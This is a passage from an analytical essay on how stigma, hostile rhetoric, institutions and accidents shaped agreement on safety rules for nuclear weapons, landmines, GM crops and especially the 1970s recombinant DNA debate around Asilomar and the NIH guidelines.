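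Nuclear weapons fit this view even better, because the most powerful insider, the United States, did not want the rule. In the 1950s, leading American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how a taboo on first use arose instead, through pressure from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without such weapons. The American government resisted because it wanted to keep the right to rely on nuclear weapons for its security. In an interview with SGI Quarterly, Tannenwald names the grassroots movement first among three main causes, and *Stigmatizing the Bomb* also gives some weight to the later military stalemate between the superpowers.

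Scholars still disagree about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, one school points to the risk of retaliation and another to moral constraints. The risk of retaliation does not easily explain the first ten years, when the United States had a near monopoly and did not use the bomb during crises in Berlin, Korea and Indochina. But Price and Tannenwald also mention shortages of bombs, doubts about their military value and chance.

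The ban on anti-personnel landmines came about faster. A coalition of campaigners publicised what mines do to civilians long after a war ends, and in December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty against them in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia and wanted mines for their own defence. The stigma against mines was strong enough to produce the treaty but not to keep these countries in it.

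All three campaigns stigmatised a weapon more than a group of people. Tannenwald describes a contest between two moral positions on nuclear weapons. The traditional military position was that a weapon is neutral and that right and wrong depend on how someone uses it. The position that won was that any use is wrong, which makes the user's character irrelevant. An officer could accept this without admitting any wrongdoing. The landmine campaign even recruited soldiers, and in 1996 retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly urged President Clinton to ban the mines.

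Stigmatising a weapon still brings blame on governments that use it, but they can avoid the blame by not using the weapon, which gives them a reason to comply. Enemy framing does not let people avoid blame this way, because it condemns them for what they supposedly are.

A more recent treaty goes further towards condemning the owners of weapons. Sauer and Reveraert (2019), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, write that supporters of the 2017 treaty want to stigmatise nuclear weapons "and their possessors". Although 122 states concluded the treaty, no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Joining would require these states to give up the weapons entirely, which is far more than refraining from first use, so it would be wrong to attribute their absence mainly to the stigma.

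### Whether vilification adds anything

Much of this evidence is about pressure, which people can apply without vilifying anyone. A town can vote against a power station even if everybody likes its managers. The case for enemy framing depends on whether attacking people's character achieved something that the vote alone would not have.

Bill McKibben's campaign against fossil fuel companies is the closest example of hostile pressure bringing rules about. Earlier climate activists had mostly sought controls on carbon across the economy without demonising an industry. In 2012 McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", and his organisation, 350.org, urged universities to sell their shares in it. Few did, and the companies' share prices hardly moved. Andrew Hoffman and Todd Schifeling analysed 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 and concluded, in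 The Conversation, that the campaign had helped once-marginal ideas such as a carbon tax gain ground in public debate.

Because this study compares news coverage over time, it cannot isolate the effect of the campaign's tone. McKibben's campaign had a villain, a simple demand and thousands of organised students, and any of these could have attracted the coverage. The ideas also changed as they spread. Business journals discussed "stranded assets", oil and coal that companies might never be able to sell, as a financial risk, which investors could act on without thinking anyone wicked. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman said that few journalists had written about such topics before. Vilification may therefore have started the discussion, while milder language helped it reach investors. However, a carbon tax remains a proposal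 even if newspapers discuss it more often.

An attack on character could plausibly add to ordinary pressure in several ways. Volunteers may work harder against a villain than against a flawed procedure. A scientist may care more about personal disgrace than about a fine the university will pay. Anger might also draw in bystanders, but the German study offers little support for this. Mayrhofer and colleagues looked separately at anger that defended climate activists against others, such as governments or companies, and found no significant effect on how articles or readers judged the moderate group.

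An experiment could settle part of the question by adding a third kind of radical group to the design that Simpson and colleagues used. This group would march peacefully and make moderate demands but call its opponents corrupt or murderous. If support for its moderate allies rose, its language alone would explain the increase. Only evidence from real negotiations could show whether insiders would then accept a rule.

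### What this view predicts

If the threat of legislation shaped the rules on recombinant DNA, scientists would have made more concessions when legislators or city councils threatened to act, and relaxed the rules as the threat faded. The timing of drafts and votes can show whether they did. Showing that vilification shaped the rules would require more personal evidence, such as a letter in which an organiser of the guidelines conceded a point for fear of looking like a villain.

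If hostile pressure brings rules about, public alarm should have preceded the pauses in gain-of-function research. If fiercer pressure brings stronger rules, the attacks on virologists after 2020 should have produced stronger rules than the much milder criticism of 2012. Those rules would support this view only if virologists came to accept them. A funding ban that the next government reverses would show only that hostile critics can win power.

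If hostile pressure brings rules about, we would expect genetically modified crops to have faced the strictest rules where campaigners were most hostile, and seed companies to have accepted those rules as a condition of selling anything. But the companies would have had little reason to accept them if campaigners kept treating approved crops as poison, because complying would not have ended the hostility.

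If fear of closure drives self-regulation, the nuclear industry should have policed itself most strictly when an accident made an industry-wide shutdown believable, as it did after Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators would then have good reason to fear an accident at their most careless competitor, whatever campaigners called them. If they tightened their standards equally in countries with polite opponents and countries with abusive ones, fear of closure would be enough to explain the change.

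## The case that institutions, interests and accidents decide the outcome

People insult one another in most disputes over technology, including some that end in a workable rule. On the institutional view, hostile language therefore explains little about why some camps agree and others do not. On this view, agreement depends more on who can veto a decision, who can take the work elsewhere, who pays for it, whether an accident happens and whether evidence of safety emerges.

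### Vetoes, money, exits and accidents

Genetically modified crops provoked protests in both the United States and Europe, with different results. American opponents threatened a boycott and demanded labels when the first modified foods appeared in the mid-1990s. Federal agencies, which had worked under a policy called the Coordinated Framework since 1986, still approved most modified crops without requiring labels. The European Union's oversight system was still incomplete when opposition surged in 1998, and officials in Brussels and in member states such as Britain stopped approving new crops. McManigal (2013) argues in *Controlling Controversial Science* that existing institutions may have shaped these outcomes as much as, or more than, other factors such as public opinion and lobbying.

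Labels helped European shoppers keep modified ingredients out of food. *Regulatory diversity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that European food manufacturers were willing to use these ingredients until labelling became compulsory in 1997. Shoppers then indicated that they would not buy the labelled products, retailers refused to stock them, and manufacturers had to change their recipes. American rules did not require a label, but many Americans might have reacted the same way to one. In a 2000 survey, 57 percent said a label would make them less likely to buy a food.

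In McManigal's other comparison, Britain permitted research on human embryonic stem cells while the United States restricted it, which counts against attributing the earlier difference to European caution. In both comparisons, the permissive country had set up a decision-making process early, the United States through the Coordinated Framework and Britain through a 1990 law on fertilisation and embryo research. However, opponents of abortion lobbied hard against stem cell research in the United States, so moral conviction may also have contributed.

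President George W. Bush restricted embryonic stem cell research in 2001 by refusing federal money for work that created new stem cells or used cells created after a deadline that August. A government that pays for research can stop much of it without persuading anyone, but a funding restriction binds only people who need the money.

People can also escape a rule by going abroad. British authorities would not let Diane Blood, a widow, conceive with sperm taken from her dying husband without his consent. In 1997 she won the right under European law to take the sperm to Belgium, where the treatment was legal, and she later had two children. A company with laboratories in several countries can similarly move work to a country that allows it, and a government that knows this may relax a rule before anyone leaves.

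An accident can change the politics of an unrelated technology. Before genetically modified foods arrived, mad cow disease had killed people and cost the British beef industry several billion pounds. McManigal thinks this experience helped make the European system vulnerable to further shocks.

### Whether evidence or interests relaxed the rules

Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that "the exertion of social interests" settled the issues around recombinant DNA, not the solution of technical problems. Those interests include governments, corporations, scientists and "sectors of the public", so her claim leaves room for public pressure. She disagrees with the view that governments relaxed their controls because the evidence had improved, although by 1984 biologists generally thought that recombinant DNA was somewhat less risky than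 they had first feared, according to *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984).

*Molecular Politics* (Wright 1994) compares American and British policy on genetic engineering from 1972 to 1982. Scientists remained uncertain about the hazards throughout, so the evidence alone did not determine policy. Unlike the American committees, the British advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and the two countries' policies differed between 1976 and 1978. After 1978, pressure to deregulate and worries about foreign competition outweighed the unions' reservations, and the policies became similar again. By the early 1980s nearly all the controls had gone.

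This comparison is good evidence that a seat on a committee can matter, at least until enough money is at stake, but weaker evidence that the science did not matter. Regulators can reasonably relax a rule when a risk looks smaller, even if uncertainty remains. Companies and scientists wanted looser rules, but they might not have got them if an experiment had revealed a serious danger.

Russell's own study of 32 states and 11 international organisations concludes that scientists were well organised internationally and mostly kept the dominant say in decisions, despite the political controversy. Many states adapted American or British safeguards. Some of them probably adopted rules without the same public fight, which would be hard to explain if such rules required hostile pressure.

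### Who counts as an expert

Dorothy Nelkin, who studied public participation in decisions about science, wrote in *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie* (1986) that expertise is an essential political resource and that controlling the production and codification of scientific knowledge is a way of exercising power. Later scholars cite her case studies from the 1970s for the finding that facts cannot overcome a conflict of values or interests, and may even reinforce it. If so, a new risk assessment may only give both camps more to argue about.

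Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, gives more weight to national political culture. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) compares how Britain, Germany and the United States handled abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and modified crops. It claims that policy choices reflect the capacity of each country's regulatory institutions to deal with scientific, social and ethical uncertainty, and that public reactions follow from a stable political culture rather than varying unpredictably from issue to issue. Her book *Designs on Nature* calls part of this culture "civic epistemology", which *Civic Epistemologies* defines as the ways a particular public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. American officials tended to justify biotechnology decisions by appealing to science, British officials to expertise, and German officials to the rationality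 of their institutions.

Institutions may also affect how bitter a dispute becomes. In 1990 Britain lowered its time limit for most abortions from 28 to 24 weeks. Doctors firmly agreed on the lower limit, and Jasanoff reports "barely a ripple of debate" about women's rights or the status of the embryo. In the United States, where the Supreme Court had made abortion a constitutional right in 1973, the issue was deeply divisive. But the way people argue is part of a political culture, so culture and rhetoric are hard to separate as explanations.

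The sociologist Thomas Gieryn treats some rhetoric as a tool that scientists use to protect their interests. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he defines boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science to draw a social boundary between it and intellectual activities labeled non-science. Scientists do this to extend their authority into areas claimed by others, to exclude rivals as amateurs or "pseudo" scientists, or to avoid blame for what other people do with their results.

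In 1982, for example, American officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that the leaks came mostly from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and hardly at all from universities. It recommended keeping most scientific communication free of government restraints. To make this argument, the panel separated basic research from technology, but when it hinted that universities needed more money, it stressed how much technology depends on basic research. Gieryn says that the panel's advice suited the profession, but he does not say that the panel was wrong about national security.

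### Why cause is hard to establish

Failed coordination can cause hostility as well as result from it. In August 1982 the US Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics meeting because Soviet and Eastern European scientists would attend. Such restrictions outraged scientists, and the journal *Science* ran an editorial titled "Hand-Cuffing Science". Officials had imposed restrictions before the anger arose, so a historian who found only the editorial might wrongly conclude that anger had prevented scientists and officials from agreeing on a rule.

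A bad procedure can also cause both the hostility and the failure to agree. *Recasting Science* argues that conventional ways of making public decisions encourage people to use scientific information unconstructively, and that consensus-based procedures could do better. If a hearing rewards each side for discrediting the other's experts, the sides will attack each other and fail to agree, even if the attacks change nobody's position.

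The choice of cases is another problem because disputes often become famous for being bitter. The sociologist Allan Mazur compared disputes between experts over nuclear power and over adding fluoride to drinking water. Comparing two such controversies can show what bitter disputes have in common, but not how they differ from quiet ones, which few people study.

A polite dispute can also become famous if it ends remarkably well. Fogelman argues that recombinant DNA drew unprecedented public attention because scientists rarely ask for regulation of their own research. Polite disputes that produced no rule attracted no such attention. Politeness will therefore seem effective to anyone who studies only famous cases, even if it makes no difference.

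Much of the history also comes from participants. *The Gene-Splicing Wars*, a 1986 book, collects reflections on the recombinant DNA dispute by fourteen of them, including biologists, officials and people from Congress and the media. Hardy, in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate*, reports that many of the scientists involved consider it one of the most bitter controversies in modern science, but calls it a fierce debate, not a war. Participants tend to remember their own side as reasonable, so their admissions deserve more weight than their praise. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) is by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health during the dispute. It opens with such an admission from Philippe Kourilsky, a French molecular biologist, who remembers the Asilomar meeting as exciting but confusing, because people discussed some basic questions chaotically and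 avoided others.

### A fair comparison

Suppose two towns, Easton and Weston, each have a laboratory that does the same risky experiments. In Easton, critics call the scientists killers, and the council requires P3 containment. In Weston, residents discuss the matter politely, and the council accepts P2. The abuse seems to have produced the stricter rule.

But suppose P3 would cost either laboratory $3 million. Easton's laboratory owns a building that would cost $20 million to replace, so it would rather pay for P3 than leave. Weston's laboratory rents its rooms and could move for $1 million, so it would rather leave. If Weston's council wants to keep the jobs, it will settle for P2 however angry the residents become.

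With more towns, one could check whether the cost of moving explains the whole difference. Here are invented results for 40 of them:

| | Hostile debate | Polite debate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cannot easily move | 12 of 16 towns require P3 | 3 of 4 towns require P3 |
| Laboratory can easily move | 1 of 4 towns requires P3 | 4 of 16 towns require P3 |
| All towns | 13 of 20 (65 percent) | 7 of 20 (35 percent) |

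Towns with hostile debates are almost twice as likely to require P3, but only because hostile debates are more common where the laboratory cannot easily move. Among those towns, 75 percent require P3, and among the others 25 percent do, whether the debate is hostile or polite.

A fair comparison would also need towns with similar legal powers, research funding conditions and histories of accidents. Their councils should have decided at about the same time, because later councils know more about the risks. Officials' views before the dispute also matter, since a council that already wanted P3 might have chosen it anyway. Neighbouring towns such as Cambridge and Somerville in Massachusetts come closer to this than whole countries do.

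A comparison can also hold too much constant. Suppose the abuse in Easton led the council to give critics seats on a review board, and the board then chose P3. Comparing Easton only with towns that had similar boards would hide the effect of the abuse.

### When rhetoric changes the institution

Easton's review board illustrates the main objection to the institutional view, which is that rhetoric can affect who becomes a member of an institution. If expertise is a political resource, as Nelkin wrote, persuading officials that an expert is dishonest takes that resource away.

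Gieryn describes such an exclusion in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where phrenologists claimed to judge people's mental character from the bumps on their skulls. In 1803 the *Edinburgh Review* accused them of "real ignorance, real hypocrisy". Anatomists later attacked their motives, arguing that religious and political ambitions had corrupted their judgement. George Combe, the best-known local phrenologist, failed to get a university chair and could not form a phrenological section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone choosing experts from such bodies would have been unlikely to choose him.

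The insults did not work quickly, however, since the public still regarded leading phrenologists as scientists in 1820. Their critics also had better arguments. William Hamilton, for example, ran experiments that seemed to contradict Combe's claims about the brain, so the attacks on motives may have added little. In Britain in the 1970s, the unions' seats on the genetic engineering group reflected the strength of the labour movement, and the group might have included them even if the debate had been polite.

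If early decisions shape later ones, as McManigal argues, rhetoric would probably matter most when a rule is first being designed. An accusation that keeps someone off the committee designing it could affect policy for decades, while the same accusation ten years later might change nothing. Historians could look for such an effect in appointment records.

### What each view predicts

If the institutional view is right, controls on recombinant DNA should have loosened as commercial interest and evidence of safety grew, whatever critics said. Pauses in gain-of-function research should follow accidents or funders' decisions. Rules on modified crops should depend on each country's approval system and on what its retailers will stock. Nuclear operators should tighten their standards after accidents such as Three Mile Island. Some of these predictions overlap with those of the other views, so the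 most useful evidence comes from the timing of changes and from comparing places that differ in little except rhetoric.

| What to look for | If enemy framing prevents shared rules | If hostile pressure brings rules about | If institutions, interests and accidents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| When camps agree | Before accusations of bad character spread, or after they fade | Soon after critics make a ban or disgrace believable | Soon after an accident, a funder's decision or new evidence |
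| Similar places with different rhetoric | The politer place gets a shared rule more easily | The place with fiercer critics gets a stricter rule | Both places get similar rules |
| Why a rule weakens | The camps stop trusting each other | The threat fades | The work becomes profitable, moves elsewhere or looks safer |
| What would count most against the view | Camps write a lasting rule together amid accusations of bad faith | Insiders accept a costly rule that nobody threatened to impose | Similar places get different rules after different rhetoric |

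## Recombinant DNA: did the scientists' agreement depend on keeping critics out?

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Paul Berg to object to an experiment. Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that the altered bacteria could spread cancer among people. The call went badly. In *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Distillations podcast from the Science History Institute, Berg's student Janet Mertz remembers Berg asking "who is this kook?" But Berg consulted friends and colleagues, could not convince himself that the experiment was risk-free, and stopped it before the end of the year.

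Rudeness did not prevent this first safety decision. Pollack had alleged a danger that Berg could check with other people, and Berg could answer the objection by giving up one experiment.

In another quarrel that summer, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), did not want to share some hybrid viruses until the recipients promised to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the new director at Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways of forcing him to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples and then persuaded the NIH to make recipients sign a memorandum on safety. The memorandum was a written rule among colleagues with no outside threat behind it, and it worked poorly. According to Fredrickson, a number of the researchers who signed it did not follow it.

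### The moratorium of 1974

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire how he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA from different sources. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for one day in April 1974. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

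In July 1974, the Berg letter (Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*) asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. The eleven signers, who included Boyer, Cohen and Watson, also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

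Scientists complied even though it interrupted their own research. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, set aside work on polio. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions in some respects. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that researchers around the world suspended such experiments, officially or unofficially, until the meeting.

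No legislature had threatened to ban the experiments, so the moratorium is good evidence that insiders can accept burdensome rules without pressure. Outside opinion still mattered a little. An article in *Science* had warned that research could be curtailed if the public doubted that scientists were responsible, and many biologists had the atomic bomb and the Vietnam War in mind. Radical critics seem to have had little direct effect. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and later a leading member of Science for the People, had isolated a gene and then denounced the achievement at a press conference as "far more frightening than hopeful". Some colleagues were angry and others amused, but research in the field continued.

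### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chose the participants for the February 1975 meeting himself. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened by telling the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else they could turn to.

The scientists were sometimes rude to each other. Fredrickson, who used the tape recordings, describes groups of specialists from several narrow fields, each suspicious that outsiders would restrict its work. A panel on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange, proposed a long and strict scheme for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which panel members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience, and Anderson then criticised their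 grammar. Watson called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning someone shouted that his group's statement had "been prostituted".

The participants attacked one another's competence and drafting but seldom their motives, which left them room to change their minds. A panel on animal viruses first recommended that most experiments go ahead under existing guidelines for tumour viruses. Only Lewis dissented, asking that such work wait for safer carrier organisms. A day later the panel issued a unanimous report endorsing both biological and physical containment for experiments that put viral or animal genes into bacteria.

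Biological containment also gave the camps something to bargain over. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged them to develop weakened organisms. People who disagreed about how dangerous an experiment was could still accept it if the host was weak enough. One group worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer virus to carry genes into bacteria.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up having the final say over the experiments. Berg said later that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson writes that they made the scientists more determined to close ranks and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers had arranged for this warning. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The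 Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists present recalls being asked to make clear how severely society would punish an accident. The threat of outside control therefore reached the meeting through sympathetic lawyers, not through people who called the scientists wicked.

Nobody polled the participants before the lawyers spoke, so the lawyers' influence is hard to measure. All three panels had already proposed rules of some kind, so fear of liability probably had more effect on how many people would accept a compromise, and how quickly, than on whether there would be one.

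The organisers spent the night writing a statement that matched the strictness of containment to the estimated hazard. The next morning a large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Berg then called for a show of hands on the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen objected that he could not support a document without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The following day the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, so American scientists who had voted against it risked their grants if they ignored it.

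### Who and what the organisers left out

On the third morning someone handed out the open letter from Science for the People. The signers, including Beckwith and Jonathan King, did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the research wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner said that most people "just read and threw away" their copies.

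No member of the group attended. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, calls the reasons complex and quotes King, who said that one left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". The critics may therefore have stayed away partly by choice. An opponent from the other extreme, the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne, was also absent. Berg had recruited him to the organising committee, but he pleaded illness. A colleague remembered him saying that "the whole damn thing was wrong", apparently because he disliked any restriction on scientific curiosity. Cobb suggests that Jerne's presence might have undermined the agreement.

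The organisers also excluded some topics. Baltimore told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that they would not discuss that use. The plasmid panel wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. When participants asked why the organisers had dropped this proposal, Baltimore replied that some people saw it as a philosophical question about free inquiry. Berg then proposed a vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment available at the time, and nearly everyone accepted it.

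That exchange is the best evidence that a narrow agenda helped. A dispute over principle had begun to hold up the final session, and the organisers ended it by removing the principle. Berg had seen a broader discussion in 1971 at a summer school in Sicily, where about 80 people argued over the ethics of genetic engineering until midnight and he could hardly raise health hazards. But nobody there was trying to write a rule, so the episode does not show that a broader discussion would have failed at Asilomar.

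Leaving weapons out of the Asilomar agreement may have made little difference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union joined that treaty but still used recombinant DNA in a secret weapons programme it had started before Asilomar. A sentence about weapons from the 150 biologists would hardly have stopped that programme.

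Berg did not invite critics who rejected the scientists' right to decide, but he invited some people who thought the research dangerous. Richard Novick, who led the plasmid panel, was a campaigner against biological weapons, and his panel's scheme later served as a template for the NIH committee. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology who feared lasting harm to evolution and ecology, also attended.

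### From guidelines to sixteen bills

The NIH did not issue full guidelines until 23 June 1976. They combined the physical levels P1 to P4 with three grades of weakened *E. coli*, and for the time being they prohibited some experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. While the committee was drafting them, *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), a paper by the 7,000-member Federation of American Scientists (FAS), described three schools of thought among biologists. The first thought the dangers exaggerated, though some of its members had reluctantly accepted the guidelines because they expected the public to demand even more. The second favoured graded containment. The third wanted much more of the work done in maximum-security laboratories, and perhaps with a different bacterium, since *E. coli* lives in people.

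According to the same newsletter, the guidelines had grown steadily stricter while many researchers had grown less worried, so new evidence of danger is unlikely to explain the stricter rules. The FAS credited the statesmanship of leading biologists, but the reluctance among members of the first school suggests that fear of the public also contributed.

Critics outside the laboratories responded differently. Science for the People told the NIH committee that it had "brushed aside" many criticisms. In the group's *Current Opinion*, its members called for an immediate moratorium on all experiments that join genes from organisms not known to exchange them in nature. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council took a more moderate course. In November 1976 they petitioned the secretary of health, education and welfare for public hearings. They complained that people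 who did the research had written the guidelines, and that the committee had seen the public's comments only as ten typed pages of questions. They also asked the secretary to make the guidelines binding on everyone in the meantime, including private companies, but took no position on whether the guidelines were strict enough.

This petition is the clearest sign that both insiders and outsiders could work with the guidelines. The environmental groups disputed who had made them and wanted them to apply more widely, but did not ask for a temporary ban while better rules were developed. No law required compliance, but Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies that supported the research adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to follow them.

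Congress tried to go further, and by 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission to license laboratories. Most of its members would have been non-biologists, though Fields notes in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that these could still be doctors or physicists. The leading proposals of 1977 mostly used the NIH guidelines as their safety standard. The argument was about who would enforce them and whether towns could add stricter rules.

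None of the bills passed. After disputes such as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, many researchers feared a patchwork of local laws and at first asked for a uniform national one. They turned against the Senate bill when they saw how much power it would give the commission. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would let federal rules override local ones. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that the university withdrew its support for a House bill when an amendment weakened that clause. Some professors who believed in the public's right to check the research kept quiet during this lobbying. Psychologists might predict such silence from moderates, although the position these professors failed to contradict was their own university's.

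Meanwhile the experiments came to look safer. In 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA to K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Early in 1978 Berg drafted a new letter pointing to more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, because the push for legislation was already fading. Kennedy had withdrawn support for his own bill after opposition from scientists. At the end of 1978 the government relaxed the guidelines, particularly for work with *E. coli*, and added more people from outside the field to the advisory committee. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

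### How the two sides spoke of each other

Most of the abuse came after Asilomar. At a forum at the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and taunted the scientists with a banner quoting Hitler on creating the perfect race, until one biologist tore it up. The banner was enemy framing, since it likened scientists who put genes into bacteria to Nazis. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* helps explain this comparison. Speculation in the 1960s about breeding better humans had shaped public understanding of the new technique, and in 1975 even the *New York Times* connected it with "armies of obedient slaves".

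Other attacks are harder to classify. Time's *Doomsday* quotes a scientist who compared the biologists' attempt to police themselves to arsonists forming a fire brigade. The comparison is insulting, but it is mainly a complaint about a conflict of interest. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, said on television that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". He was condemning the work, not Berg, who was sitting beside him. Science for the People could also be fair to the other side. In *Dealing With Experts*, published in its magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) wrote of remarkable applications as well as grim hazards.

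On the scientists' side, Watson was the most scornful. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of, and called himself a "jackass" for signing the Berg letter. In 1977 he described the affair as a tactical mistake by scientists frightened of their own bad dreams. He was accusing people, including his allies and his earlier self, of being foolish rather than evil.

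Berg believed that the hostility did damage. In a letter opposing a bill, he told a California legislator that the subject had become "riddled with intrigue, distrust, and cynicism", which made the questions harder to resolve. His testimony deserves some weight because he had spent years looking for agreement, but he was arguing against the bill. The provisions that he said insulted him would also have restricted research whatever the tone of the debate, so scientists had reasons to fight the bills apart from the insults. There is no sign that the banner or any other insult changed a vote in Congress or made a negotiator walk out.

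### What produced the agreement

The order of events fits the claim that camps agree more easily before accusations of bad character spread. Scientists agreed on the moratorium in 1974 and the Asilomar statement in 1975, and the worst abuse came in 1976 and 1977. But no national law was under consideration before the abuse began, and a law is much harder to agree on than an interim guideline. The failure of the bills is therefore weak evidence about the effect of hostility.

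Trust among insiders probably mattered most to the moratorium. The scientists who called for it could not enforce it, so it depended on researchers believing that their competitors would also stop. Fear of outside control became more important at Asilomar and while the NIH was writing its guidelines. Dissenters then had to follow the guidelines to keep their federal grants. Most of the reassuring evidence about the risks came later, so it explains little about why scientists adopted the rules, but it helps explain why they could relax them.

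Even there, interests and evidence are hard to separate. Anderson and a colleague had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 posed a low risk, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such calculations. By 1977 scientists had a strong motive to revisit them, because a convincing case for safety was their best argument against legislation. That motive does not make the Falmouth conclusion wrong. The 250 harmless studies were weaker evidence because they could not rule out the rare catastrophe that the most cautious biologists feared.

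Keeping critics out made the agreement easier to reach, but the agreement probably didn't depend on it. The cautious biologists at Asilomar wanted strict rules and got many of them. One or two members of Science for the People could not have outvoted the rest, though they might have forced a debate on weapons or human genetic engineering that would have taken up the last morning. Excluding those subjects probably helped the agreement more than excluding critics did. The guidelines survived when the government later added more outsiders to the advisory committee, which was still meeting in 1990. But by then the members were regulating research that looked much safer, so they had less to disagree about.

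Excluding critics also exposed the organisers to the complaint that scientists had made the decision alone, which Berg could have weakened by inviting more people. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, writes that the organisers had hoped to keep the question of risk among scientists, but it quickly became a public dispute. Fredrickson says the angry phase began at the end of Asilomar and lasted about five years. Some of that anger would probably have arisen whatever Berg did, because newspapers had begun to print alarming stories.

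Historians returned to this complaint on Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not its specific rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean, and trace how Asilomar influenced the organization's later role advising governments. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. Baltimore, one of the last surviving organisers, told Distillations that things would have been "a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted.

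In February 2025 scientists and others met at Asilomar again to discuss the future of biotechnology. GMWatch (2025) reported that 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement during the meeting challenging the democratic legitimacy of any policy the participants might propose.

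## Cambridge and Somerville: what public attacks did to local safety rules

Early in 1976, while the NIH was still drafting its guidelines, Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA on its campus in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mark Ptashne was behind the project, and the NIH was providing $500,000. The city required a public meeting about the construction, which Harvard announced in the classified advertisements of a local paper. The notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

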